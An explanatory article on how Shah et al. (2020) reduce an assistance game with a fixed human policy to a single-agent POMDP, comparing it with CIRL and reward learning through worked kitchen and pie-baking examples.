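# The assistance POMDP: how Shah et al. (2020) turn an assistance game into a single-agent problem

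## The assistance game and its fixed human policy

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that has to help a person without knowing what she wants. The machine scores well only when the outcome is good by her standards, which it learns about by watching and interacting with her. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use the model to work out how such a machine ought to act. In 2020 Rohin Shah and nine co-authors wrote *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which argues for this model over the more common approach of estimating a person's goal and then acting on the estimate. The paper holds the human's behaviour fixed, which turns the two-player game into a decision problem for the machine alone. The definitions here come from later papers that restate them and from an interview with Shah on TalkRL, a podcast about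 reinforcement learning.

### Decisions with something hidden

Suppose a kitchen robot works alongside Alice, who wants either tea or coffee this morning. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the cups are and whether the water has boiled. An *action* is something a player does at one time step, such as filling the kettle, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, and it is high if Alice gets the drink she wanted. Later rewards usually count for less, so a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them by a constant proportion per step. With γ = 0.9, a drink worth 1 now is worth 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance.

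If the robot could see everything that matters, these ingredients would make up a Markov decision process (MDP), and it could choose well from the current state alone. But it can't see which drink Alice wants. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the agent receives observations that give some information about it. Something Alice did ten steps ago may still be a clue, so in general a POMDP policy has to use the whole history of observations and actions. The agent can condense that history into a *belief*, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. A robot that starts at even odds and then watches Alice take down the teapot should shift towards tea. How far it should shift depends on Alice's habits, specifically how often she takes down the teapot when she wants coffee.

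### Two earlier models

Shah says in the TalkRL interview that the general idea was not new. The aim was to explain why he was so keen on models that others had already proposed. He names two predecessors, which differ in where they place the human in the model.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) introduced the hidden-goal MDP. At the start of an episode, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to reach. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not the goal, and the two take turns acting. Along with the states and the transition function, the model includes the person's policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state under each goal. Fern and colleagues stress that this policy "need not be optimal in any sense", so she can be clumsy or forgetful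 as long as the policy describes how that affects her actions.

Two years later, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the person a player. In their model, CIRL, the human and robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The researchers look for the best pair of policies the two could choose if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. They identify treating the human as a player as the key difference from the hidden-goal model. A player who shares a reward with the robot may go out of her way to show it what she likes, whereas a person modeled as part of the environment has no reason to teach it.

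Shah and his co-authors in effect combine the two by keeping a two-player game in the style of CIRL and attaching a single human policy to it. The person is then again, as Shah puts it, "a part of the environment", with behaviour that depends on θ.

### The definition

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, restate the game in order to study how AI systems can avoid collateral damage. They write it as a tuple, an ordered list of ingredients:

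M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^A}, T, s_0, γ, ⟨Θ, R_θ, D⟩⟩

- S is the set of world states, and s_0 is the state in which play begins.
- A^H is the set of actions open to the human, and A^A the set open to the assistant.
- T is the transition function. It takes a state and one action from each player and returns a probability distribution over the next state.
- γ is the discount factor, here strictly between 0 and 1.
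- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ picks out one reward function, R_θ.
- D is the prior, a probability distribution over Θ that describes how likely each goal is before anyone has acted.

In Alice's kitchen, Θ has two members, tea and coffee, but it can be far larger. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft where θ is the complete plan of a house, with more than 10^400 possible plans. They add that in a programming task, θ might be a set of tests the finished code should pass. θ can thus encode any information that determines what counts as success.

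The game starts with θ drawn at random from D. Only the human sees θ, though both players know D. At each step, both act and receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state.

The version that Turner and colleagues use is narrower than the original. It is *fully observable*, meaning that both players see the entire state of the world, so only θ is hidden. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that the 2020 definition also allows partial observation of the world. Their tuple adds a set of possible observations for each player and a distribution over what the players observe after a given pair of actions. Turner and colleagues' version is also *communicative*, which means that the human's actions do not affect the transitions. Alice could point at the tea caddy but could not boil the water herself.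 Finally, Turner and colleagues make the reward depend only on the current state, which they note is their own departure. A more general reward can also depend on the players' actions, for example by penalizing Alice's effort.

A game on its own does not yet give the assistant a well-posed task, because its results depend on what the human does. So the definition adds a human policy π^H, the rule that gives the probability of each human action given the situation and θ. The pair ⟨M, π^H⟩ is an *assistance problem*. Any assistant policy π^A now has a definite expected reward:

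ER(π^A) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

The reward at step t, r_t, is R_θ applied to the state, the two actions and the next state. Turner and colleagues keep this general form in the formula even though their own rewards need only the state. E is the average over the draw of θ from D, the randomness in the transitions, and any randomness in the two policies. A *solution* of ⟨M, π^H⟩ is an assistant policy with the highest possible expected reward, which game theorists call a *best response* to π^H. Because D is part of the average, a solution need not serve every possible Alice well. If coffee drinkers are rare enough and give few signs of their preference, the best policy may be to make tea, even though some Alices will be disappointed.

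The human's policy can depend on θ, while the assistant's can depend only on the history, which in the formulation of Laidlaw and colleagues consists of the states so far and both players' past actions. The history has to exclude rewards, because an assistant that could observe them could often infer θ from them without paying any attention to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human's policy depend on the full history as well as θ, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues restrict it to the current state and θ for simplicity.

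### What fixing the policy does

A made-up example shows how much depends on π^H. Alice reaches for either the tea cup or the coffee cup, and then the robot prepares one drink. The reward is 1 if the robot prepares the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. Before she reaches, she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. There is no discounting.

| Alice's policy | Best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
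| Reaches for the matching cup 9 times in 10 | Make the drink that matches the cup | 0.9 |
| Reaches for the nearest cup, whatever she wants | Make either drink | 0.5 |
| Always reaches for the opposite cup | Make the drink that does not match the cup | 1 |

The game M is the same in every row, and only the human policy changes. A robot policy that is right for one row can fail completely in another. For example, matching the cup earns 0 in the last row.

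Without a fixed π^H, M may not determine which pair of policies the two players should adopt. If Alice always reaches for the matching cup and the robot interprets her reach that way, they score 1. They also score 1 if she always reaches for the opposite cup and the robot inverts the signal. Both pairs are optimal, but the robot misreads Alice's goal if she follows one convention and it follows the other. Emmons and colleagues note that assistance games in general can have several optimal pairs, because there may be several ways to communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which keeps the human as a second player, identifies tasks that avoid this difficulty. In these tasks, both players can independently arrive at the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, and the robot becomes certain of the goal after a single step.

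Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, was interviewed on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI. The host asked him whether analysts should fix a relatively simple human policy or expect people to reach an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. He said to think about equilibria "carefully", because although elaborate codes can carry a lot of information about a goal, there is no limit to how badly things can go if the person encodes by one convention and the machine decodes by another. He also said the human policy is "not arbitrary or controllable", since biology, training and upbringing constrain it. That is a good reason to fix it, because designers can choose the assistant's policy but have little control over the person's.

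Because the human policy is fixed, the search no longer covers improvements to it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A person who acts as if the robot weren't there makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot's best response is to infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she had made one of each, her own items would have been worth 0.04 less, but the same robot would have made 50 of each, worth 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips, for a total of 51.

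An optimal pair of policies uses such opportunities to teach, but a best response to the person who ignores the robot cannot, because it takes her choice of paperclips as given. A designer can write a π^H that teaches, but the teaching is then an assumption built into the problem, whereas in CIRL it results from solving the problem. Russell (2020), in the *2020 Progress Report* of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group behind much of this work, accordingly describes "assistance POMDPs" as a restriction of general assistance games.

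Fixing π^H also brings in two assumptions. The first is that the assistant knows π^H. It may be unsure what Alice wants, but it knows how she would behave if she wanted tea. This is a strong assumption. Fern and colleagues had already observed that an assistant will often lack accurate information about the person's policy and will have to estimate it, which can introduce errors.

The other assumption is that the rule stays the same whichever policy the assistant adopts. The human can still respond to what the assistant does. If the robot puts the kettle on, the state changes, and π^H can have Alice fetch the milk. If her policy takes in the history, she can even grow more cautious after the robot has made mistakes. But she cannot choose a different rule because she knows how this particular robot draws its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell mentioned in the AXRP interview that some people avoid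 clicking on an item because they know the recommender system will then show them more like it. A fixed policy can include that habit, but the habit cannot depend on whether the recommender learns from clicks unless something in the state or the history reveals whether it does.

A fixed rule can even describe someone who is still finding out what she likes. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, had earlier led a project on this situation, which he describes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. His simulated humans did not know their own reward function at the start. Each followed one of five simple learning algorithms, trying options and shifting towards those that gave more reward. Each human's choices changed as she learned, but her algorithm did not, so the robot still had a fixed rule to respond to. The robot's task was harder, though, because it had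 to track what she believed about her tastes as well as the tastes themselves.

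## Deriving the single-agent POMDP

Once the human policy is fixed, only the assistant has decisions left to make. Laidlaw et al. credit Shah et al. with showing that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which they call an *assistance POMDP*. In principle, any method for solving POMDPs can therefore find an optimal assistant.

In the TalkRL interview, Shah calls this a "relatively simple reduction" and outlines its two steps. The reward parameter θ becomes a part of the state that the assistant cannot observe, and Alice's behaviour becomes part of the transition dynamics, which depend on θ. To the assistant, Alice is then a little like the kettle in that she responds to the situation with known probabilities, but her responses depend on what she wants and so give information about it.

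The derivation below is built from the definitions in the previous section and is not the 2020 paper's own proof. It covers the simplest case, in which both players see the whole world state and act simultaneously, and the human policy is *Markov*, meaning her action probabilities depend only on the current state and θ.

### Building the POMDP

Each ingredient of the POMDP comes from the assistance problem ⟨M, π^H⟩:

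- The state is a triple (s, u, θ), where s is the world state and u is the human's last action. At the start, s is s_0, u is blank and θ comes from the prior D.
- The actions are the assistant's own, A^A.
- The observation is the pair (s, u), so the assistant sees everything except θ.
- The discount factor γ stays the same.

That leaves the transitions and the reward. Suppose the state is (s, u, θ) and the assistant chooses a^A. The human's action a^H comes from π^H, the next world state s' comes from T, and θ stays as it was. The new state is (s', a^H, θ), with probability

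π^H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s' | s, a^H, a^A)

Any transition that would change θ has probability 0. The old u does not appear in the formula because it is in the state only so that the assistant can observe it. Without u in the state, the assistant would see only the effects of Alice's actions, and in a communicative game, where her actions do not affect the world, it would learn nothing from them. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) factor the dynamics the same way for a human with a fixed policy, except that they treat her action as an observation that accompanies the transition, which gives the same result.

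*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) gives another way to picture the problem. There is one ordinary MDP for each possible goal, all with the same states. The assistant starts each episode in one of these MDPs and cannot see which one.

The assistant commits to a^A before it knows what the human will do, so the POMDP's reward is an average over her possible actions and the next states they lead to:

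r(s, θ, a^A) = Σ π^H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s' | s, a^H, a^A) · R_θ(s, a^H, a^A, s')

The sum runs over all a^H and s'. As in the original game, the assistant must not observe the reward, which could reveal θ. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, placing a correct block adds 1 to the reward and placing a wrong one subtracts 1, so an assistant that saw the reward could work out the house plan by trial and error. A designer can still use rewards to train an assistant in simulation, where θ is known, as long as the policy does not receive them as input.

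### Why the solutions coincide

By step t, the assistant in the POMDP has observed every world state so far and all the human's past actions, and it remembers its own. This is the same history h_t it would have in the original game, so any policy for one problem is also a policy for the other.

Take any such policy π^A. In the game, the probability of a complete run of play is

D(θ) · ∏ π^H(a_t^H | s_t, θ) · π^A(a_t^A | h_t) · T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t^H, a_t^A)

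where the product runs over the time steps. The POMDP has the same factors. It merely groups π^H with T as a single transition rule, and regrouping doesn't change a product. Each assistant policy therefore produces the same distribution over runs in both problems.

Each policy also has the same expected reward, ER(π^A), in both problems. The reward at each step of the assistance problem depends on the human's actual action and the actual next state, whereas the POMDP uses the average reward over both, which leaves the expected value unchanged. The same policies are therefore optimal in both problems, and a policy that falls 0.01 short of the best possible expected reward in the POMDP also falls 0.01 short in the assistance problem. This is useful because solvers for large POMDPs usually find only approximate solutions.

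The argument requires π^H to stay fixed when π^A changes. Malik and colleagues point out that a human who plans for changes in the robot's belief violates this condition. The dynamics then depend on the robot's intended plan, so the problem is no longer a POMDP.

### Updating the belief

Only θ is hidden, so the assistant's belief b is a probability distribution over Θ. Suppose the human takes action a^H in state s and the world moves to s'. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in each θ is proportional to the old belief times the probability of what happened if θ were true:

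b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s' | s, a^H, a^A)

The last factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the beliefs are scaled to add up to 1. The assistant's own choice of action cancels for the same reason. What remains is

b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ)

All the evidence about θ therefore comes from the human's actions. Once the assistant has seen what Alice did, it learns nothing more about her goal from the resulting state of the kitchen. It can affect how much it learns only by changing the situations in which she acts. Fern and Tadepalli allow transitions to depend on the goal, which they find convenient for modeling some kinds of communication. In that case, T stays in the formula.

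For a constructed example, suppose Alice is equally likely to want tea or coffee. At each step she glances at the tea caddy with probability 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.3 if she wants coffee. After one glance, the robot's belief in tea is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

A second glance raises the belief in tea to 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.9. Each glance is three times as likely under tea as under coffee, so it triples the odds of tea, from 1:1 to 3:1 and then to 9:1. A step without a glance has probability 0.1 under tea and 0.7 under coffee, so it divides the odds by 7. If the next step had no glance, the belief in tea would drop from 0.9 to about 0.56.

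### Planning with the belief

The pair (s, b) contains everything from the history that matters for future rewards. The assistant can forget u, because the belief already includes what that action revealed. The best expected reward from any point on, V(s, b), satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it:

V(s, b) = max Σ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s' | s, a^H, a^A) · [R_θ(s, a^H, a^A, s') + γ V(s', b')]

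The maximum is over the assistant's actions a^A, and the sum is over θ, a^H and s'. The new belief b' comes from the update rule, so it depends on a^H. The maximum is outside the sum because the assistant must choose one action without knowing θ. If it were inside the sum over θ, the formula would describe an assistant that could choose a different action for each value of θ.

Suppose the robot can make a drink immediately or watch Alice for one step and then make it. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and γ is 0.9. If the robot acts immediately, it expects 0.5. If it watches, Alice glances at the caddy with probability 0.6, and tea is then right with probability 0.75. Otherwise, the belief in tea falls to 0.125, so coffee is right with probability 0.875. The expected reward from watching is

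0.9 × (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.875) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Watching is therefore better, even though the reward function has no term for information. It is valuable only because it leads to a better choice of drink.

### Other kinds of human and assistant

In some formulations, the human sees the assistant's current action before choosing her own. In Turner and colleagues' formulation, for instance, the history given to the human policy ends with that action. The derivation still works if π^H(a^H | s, a^A, θ) replaces π^H(a^H | s, θ) throughout. A robot can then hold up the tea caddy and learn from Alice's reaction within the same step. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the robot instead sees the human's action before choosing its own. The POMDP state must then contain her current action instead of her last one, and the robot updates its belief before acting.

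If the human's behaviour depends on the past, the POMDP needs a larger state. Suppose Alice intervenes more often after the robot has made mistakes. The world state may not record those mistakes, so the POMDP's state must also include her memory, m, with a rule for updating it. Her policy becomes π^H(a^H | s, m, θ). In the worst case, m is the whole history, and the number of possible states grows rapidly with the length of the episode.

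The memory need not be hidden. If it records only events that the assistant also saw, the assistant can keep its own copy. Alice's count of mistakes is slightly harder to track, since serving coffee is a mistake only if she wanted tea, but the assistant can keep a separate count for each possible θ. If her memory includes something private, such as her mood, the assistant's belief has to cover that as well as θ.

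The same method can handle some uncertainty about π^H. A designer can add a hidden label for the type of person, such as careful or careless, and give the assistant a prior over the types. The assistant then updates a joint belief over types and goals, but it won't always learn what the person wants. In the earlier example, one type of Alice always reaches for the cup that matches the drink she wants, and the other always reaches for the opposite cup. If the two types are equally likely whichever drink she wants, the assistant's belief in tea stays at 0.5 however often she reaches for the tea cup.

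When the world is also partly hidden, as in the games that Emmons and colleagues study, each player acts on its own history of observations. The POMDP's hidden state then includes θ, the world state, and the human's memory of what she has seen. The transition function no longer cancels from the belief update, because the assistant must also infer the world state. Alice's actions also become harder to interpret. If she walks past the tea caddy, she may want coffee, or she may not have noticed the caddy.

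### CIRL's reduction

CIRL also reduces to a POMDP, but a different one, because it seeks the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an existing technique that introduces an imaginary coordinator, which sees only what both players can see and instructs them at every step. Because the coordinator does not know θ, it gives the human a decision rule δ that assigns an action to every possible θ, and she applies the rule to the true one.

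In the resulting POMDP, as Malik and colleagues describe it, a state consists of a world state and θ. An action pairs a decision rule for the human with an action for the robot, and the observation is the human's last action. In their cooking example, one decision rule is for the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup.

The number of rules is |A^H|^|Θ|, the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of reward parameters. With 5 human actions and 10 values of θ, the coordinator has 5^10 = 9,765,625 rules to choose from at each step. If the robot also has 5 actions, there are 48,828,125 combinations of a rule and a robot action. The assistance POMDP has only the robot's 5 actions, because π^H already determines how the human acts under each θ.

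The coordinator can pick rules that make the human's actions informative, since an action rules out every θ for which δ prescribes a different one. Fixing π^H gives up this freedom, which can greatly reduce performance. Malik and colleagues used a cooking task to compare the optimal pair with a robot that responds to a human who plans as if she were alone. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while the other pair failed up to half the time. In one optimal solution, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but adding bread or meat could leave the robot unsure which dish she wants, because both dishes need them.

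Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes designers can program both actors to follow a coordinated policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the human's rules by planning backwards from the last step. When their method reaches an earlier step, it already has the robot's later response to each human action. Because the human knows θ, the planner can calculate the value to her of each of her actions and keep only the best. It then searches over only the robot's actions, which reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. They proved that the result is still optimal. In a version of the cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs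 solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

Their method also works for an imperfect human, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value to her. Her policy is still not fixed in the sense of an assistance problem, because if the robot changes its plan, the values of her actions change, and so does her behaviour.

### How hard the problem remains

Fixing the human policy matters most for games with a partly hidden world. Emmons and colleagues note that finding an optimal pair of policies for these games is NEXP-hard in general. NEXP is a class that includes problems known to need exponential time. Fixing π^H turns even these games into single-agent POMDPs, but Turner and colleagues note that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard in general, whereas MDPs can be solved efficiently. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can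 solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists do not expect efficient algorithms for PSPACE-hard problems.

Fern and Tadepalli proved that assistance POMDPs are no easier than general POMDPs in the worst case, although θ never changes and the human's actions give evidence about it. In hidden-goal MDPs with a limited number of steps, deciding whether any assistant policy can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the environment is deterministic.

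In their proof, Shah et al. turn a known PSPACE-complete logic puzzle into an assistance problem. Two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and the question is whether the second player can always make every clause of a formula true. In the assistance version, the person secretly picks one clause as her goal and sets her variables by coin flips. The assistant sets the other variables and earns a reward of 1 if her clause ends up true. It doesn't know which clause she picked, so it can be certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true whatever she flips. Deciding whether an expected reward of 1 is possible therefore solves the puzzle. The person's coin flips supply all the randomness, so the problem is no easier when the environment is deterministic.

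Fern and Tadepalli call these hard cases "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information. They also studied an easier class of problems, in which the assistant suggests an action at each step. The person accepts the suggestion if it suits her goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a simple policy does well. The assistant discards goals that don't fit what the person has done, then suggests the action that suits the remaining goals with the highest combined prior probability. Each rejected suggestion cuts the total prior probability of the remaining goals at least in half. With eight equally likely goals, the person rejects at most three suggestions.

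Exact planning for general assistance problems must account for every belief the assistant could reach. With two goals, a belief is a single probability, but the Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible house plans, too many for an assistant to list a probability for each. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in 2026, still describes planning over beliefs as intractable for a robot that has to choose its actions as it goes, despite an exponential improvement on CIRL's original reduction.

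## What an optimal assistant does that reward learning cannot

Assistance POMDPs are hard to solve, so a designer needs a reason to prefer them to the usual, simpler alternative, *reward learning*. Reward learning splits the work between two modules. One interacts with the person and estimates her reward function, possibly as a full probability distribution over θ. The other uses this estimate to choose actions that maximize expected reward. In the TalkRL interview, Shah argues that an assistant can do better because a single module does both jobs, so its plans can account for what it expects to learn later.

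### Passive and active reward learning

In *passive* reward learning, the person supplies information and the system only updates its estimate of the reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the standard example, a person demonstrates a whole task, usually by operating the robot remotely, and the robot infers which reward function she was pursuing. The robot then does the task alone in a separate episode.

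In *active* reward learning, the system chooses what to ask. It might show her two routes and ask which she prefers. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) try to find a good policy with as few answers from the expert as possible.

Reward learning, like assistance, can leave the system uncertain about θ when it starts to act. Shah mentions that the system would then typically maximize the average reward over the remaining reward functions, though a more cautious one could maximize the worst case or the fifth percentile.

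Shah also distinguishes reward learning, in this sense, from learning from human feedback, which is a way to train a system, for example on people's comparisons of two videos of its behaviour. Reward learning and assistance describe what the system does once it exists, and he says human feedback could train either type of system.

### When the two approaches coincide

According to Shah, reward learning is equivalent to assistance when the assistance problem is *communicative*, meaning that human actions only convey information, and *two-phase*, meaning that all the learning happens before any of the acting. He does not give the proof in the interview, but a simple version is easy to construct.

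An active reward learning problem can be turned into an assistance problem. In the original problem, the system asks k questions, and a known rule P(c | q, θ) gives the probability that a person with parameter θ gives answer c to question q. In the assistance version, the assistant can only ask these questions for the first k steps, and the human's actions are her answers, so her policy π^H is the rule P. During these steps the world stays in its initial state and there is no reward. Afterwards the assistant takes physical actions, and the human does nothing that depends on θ. A best response asks the most useful questions, updates its belief and then acts on it, as a good reward learner would. The same construction covers passive reward learning if the assistant has only one possible action during the first k steps.

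Now go the other way, from an assistance problem with both restrictions. The human's actions don't change the world, so they matter only as evidence about θ. She gives no evidence after the first phase, so the assistant's belief b is final when it begins to act. Its expected reward from then on is

Σ b(θ) · E[r_0 + γ r_1 + …] under R_θ = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + …] under R̄

where R̄ is the average of the functions R_θ, weighted by b. The two sides are equal because the course of events in the second phase no longer depends on θ. The assistant faces an ordinary MDP with reward R̄, and it can hand that MDP to a separate acting module without losing anything.

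Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used the same split in 2016 to model apprenticeship learning as a game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. In their example with paperclips and staples, suppose a person makes two staples whenever θ, the value of a paperclip, is below 1/3. A robot that starts with a uniform prior over θ and sees the person make two staples then considers every value from 0 to 1/3 equally likely. They proved that the robot should act as if θ were the mean of that range, 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75, rather than 50 of each item, which would be worth 50.

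Averaging is safe there because the robot will learn nothing more. But if an answer may still arrive, R̄ leaves out the assistant's ability to choose differently after each possible answer.

### Planning around an answer that comes later

In Shah et al.'s main example, a robot has to bake Alice a pie but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. The crust is the same for all three, so the sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie.

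We can illustrate the plan's value with invented numbers. The three fillings are equally likely. The right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 4, so a guess is worth 6 on average. Each task takes one step, Alice can answer from the second step on, and γ is 0.9.

| Plan | Step in which the pie is baked | Average value of the pie | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crust, ask, bake | 3 | 10 | 8.1 |
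| Wait, ask, crust, bake | 4 | 10 | 7.29 |
| Crust, guess and bake | 2 | 6 | 5.4 |

A reward learner has to finish learning before it acts, so it can choose only between the bottom two plans. The optimal assistant earns 8.1 because it makes the crust before Alice gets home. Its plan has a branch for each answer she might give, and the crust is useful in every branch.

The advantage grows if there is more work to do while she is away. Suppose the crust takes five steps and she is also away for five. The assistant then earns 5.31, while a reward learner earns 3.14 if it waits for her answer and 3.54 if it guesses.

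The optimal assistant doesn't always ask. If a wrong pie were worth 9, a guess would be worth 9.33 on average. Asking would guarantee the right pie, worth 10, but the extra step would reduce its value to 9, so the assistant would make the crust and guess. This is why Shah calls learning about θ an "instrumental action".

### Alternating between learning and acting

Shah says people often suggested alternating between reward learning and acting, so the paper named this approach *interactive reward learning* to show why it doesn't work. In his example, the system repeatedly learns for ten steps and then acts for ten, but the two modules still don't communicate.

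In the pie example, that schedule does badly. If learning comes first, the robot gets its answer in step 2 but can't make the crust until step 11, and the pie is worth 3.14. If acting comes first, the three pies are each worth 6 on average, so the acting module makes the crust, picks a filling and bakes, which earns 5.4. It doesn't stop after the crust because its plan doesn't account for the question that the learning module will ask later.

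One schedule does reach 8.1. If the first acting phase lasts exactly one step, the robot makes the crust, is forced to stop, asks Alice, and bakes the right pie. But whoever sets the phase lengths has to do the planning for the robot, because they have to know that the first step of work is useful whatever Alice wants and that the next is not.

With a small change to the example, even this solution fails. Suppose the robot has enough dough for one crust. It can make the plain crust, or a special apple crust that makes any pie worth 1 more but only takes apple filling. An acting module that ignores later learning makes the apple crust, because that crust averages 7 and the plain one averages 6. If the acting phase ends there, the robot asks Alice a question whose answer it can no longer use, and earns 5.67 on average. It does best by waiting for her answer before making anything, which earns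 7.53. An optimal assistant makes the plain crust first and still earns 8.1. No choice of phase lengths lets the alternating robot earn that much, because it makes the apple crust whenever it acts before asking.

Control theorists have studied a similar problem called *dual control*, in which an action both changes a system and reveals something about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes two common shortcuts. A *certainty-equivalent* controller acts as if its current mean estimate of the unknown quantity were correct. A cautious controller accounts for uncertainty but does not plan to reduce it. It acts less forcefully as uncertainty grows, which can stop it from learning.

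The performance lost to such shortcuts can keep growing over time. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) compares controllers with a baseline that fixes all its actions in advance. When actions have an intermediate effect on the quality of observations, a controller that occasionally probes for information beats this baseline by an amount that grows at least linearly with time. The certainty-equivalent controller updates its estimate throughout, but its advantage over the baseline stays bounded unless the effect is strong, in which case it also grows linearly. The hidden quantity here is the state of a physical system, not a person's goal, but the certainty-equivalent controller falls short for the same reason as the alternating robot.

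### Asking only what matters

The second advantage Shah claims is that an optimal assistant asks relevant questions. He imagines a new household robot that sets out to learn θ by asking Alice what time she likes to have dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions are about her reward function. A person wouldn't ask the last one because the situation probably won't come up, but a learning module can't rule it out for that reason without access to the robot's plans and predictions.

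Some active reward learning fits this description. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), for example, picks the question expected to reveal the most about the true reward function, whether or not the answer would affect what the robot does.

Lindner and colleagues show that a reward learner can be more selective. In their introductory example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the robot can solve the task by asking only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four. With their method, the robot finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals the most about that difference.

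This weakens, or at least narrows, Shah's second point. The equivalence already implies that an optimal two-phase assistant chooses its questions for their effect on the second phase, but it cannot postpone a question until the need arises. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Martians land, that knowing Alice's favourite hiding place would then add 10 in value, and that having her answer subtracts 0.1. Asking now has an expected net value of 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, while asking only if they land has an expected net value of 0.001 × (10 − 0.1) = 0.0099. A two-phase learner cannot wait to see whether they land, so it should not ask at all.

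Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule for a single question. If V(b) is the expected value of the best action under belief b, and b_c is the belief after answer c, then the net value of question q is

Σ P(c | q, b) · V(b_c) − V(b) − cost

The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and otherwise acts. Language models estimated the quantities used to calculate net value in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

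*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an assistance POMDP. Its agent also considers that the user may correct it after it acts. If a correction takes little effort, acting on a guess can be as informative as asking, and in a question-answering test the agent did ask less when simulated users could correct it. In household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, the agent satisfied 56% of the preferences of simulated users it had no examples of. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

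The cooking agent asked all its questions before it took any physical action, although the systems it was compared with could mix the two. Its success is evidence for choosing questions by their effect on the task, but it doesn't measure the gain from making the crust first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave full mixing of questions and actions to future work.

### Learning while Alice works

An assistant can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's example, a robot starts by putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is obviously useful. Meanwhile, Alice begins to collect ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

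Alice's actions change the kitchen and aren't meant to tell the robot anything, so the problem is not communicative. It is not two-phase either, because the robot learns from her actions while it helps. The assistant can therefore help with the cake she is making now, while a reward learner could watch her bake an entire cake and then help the next time.

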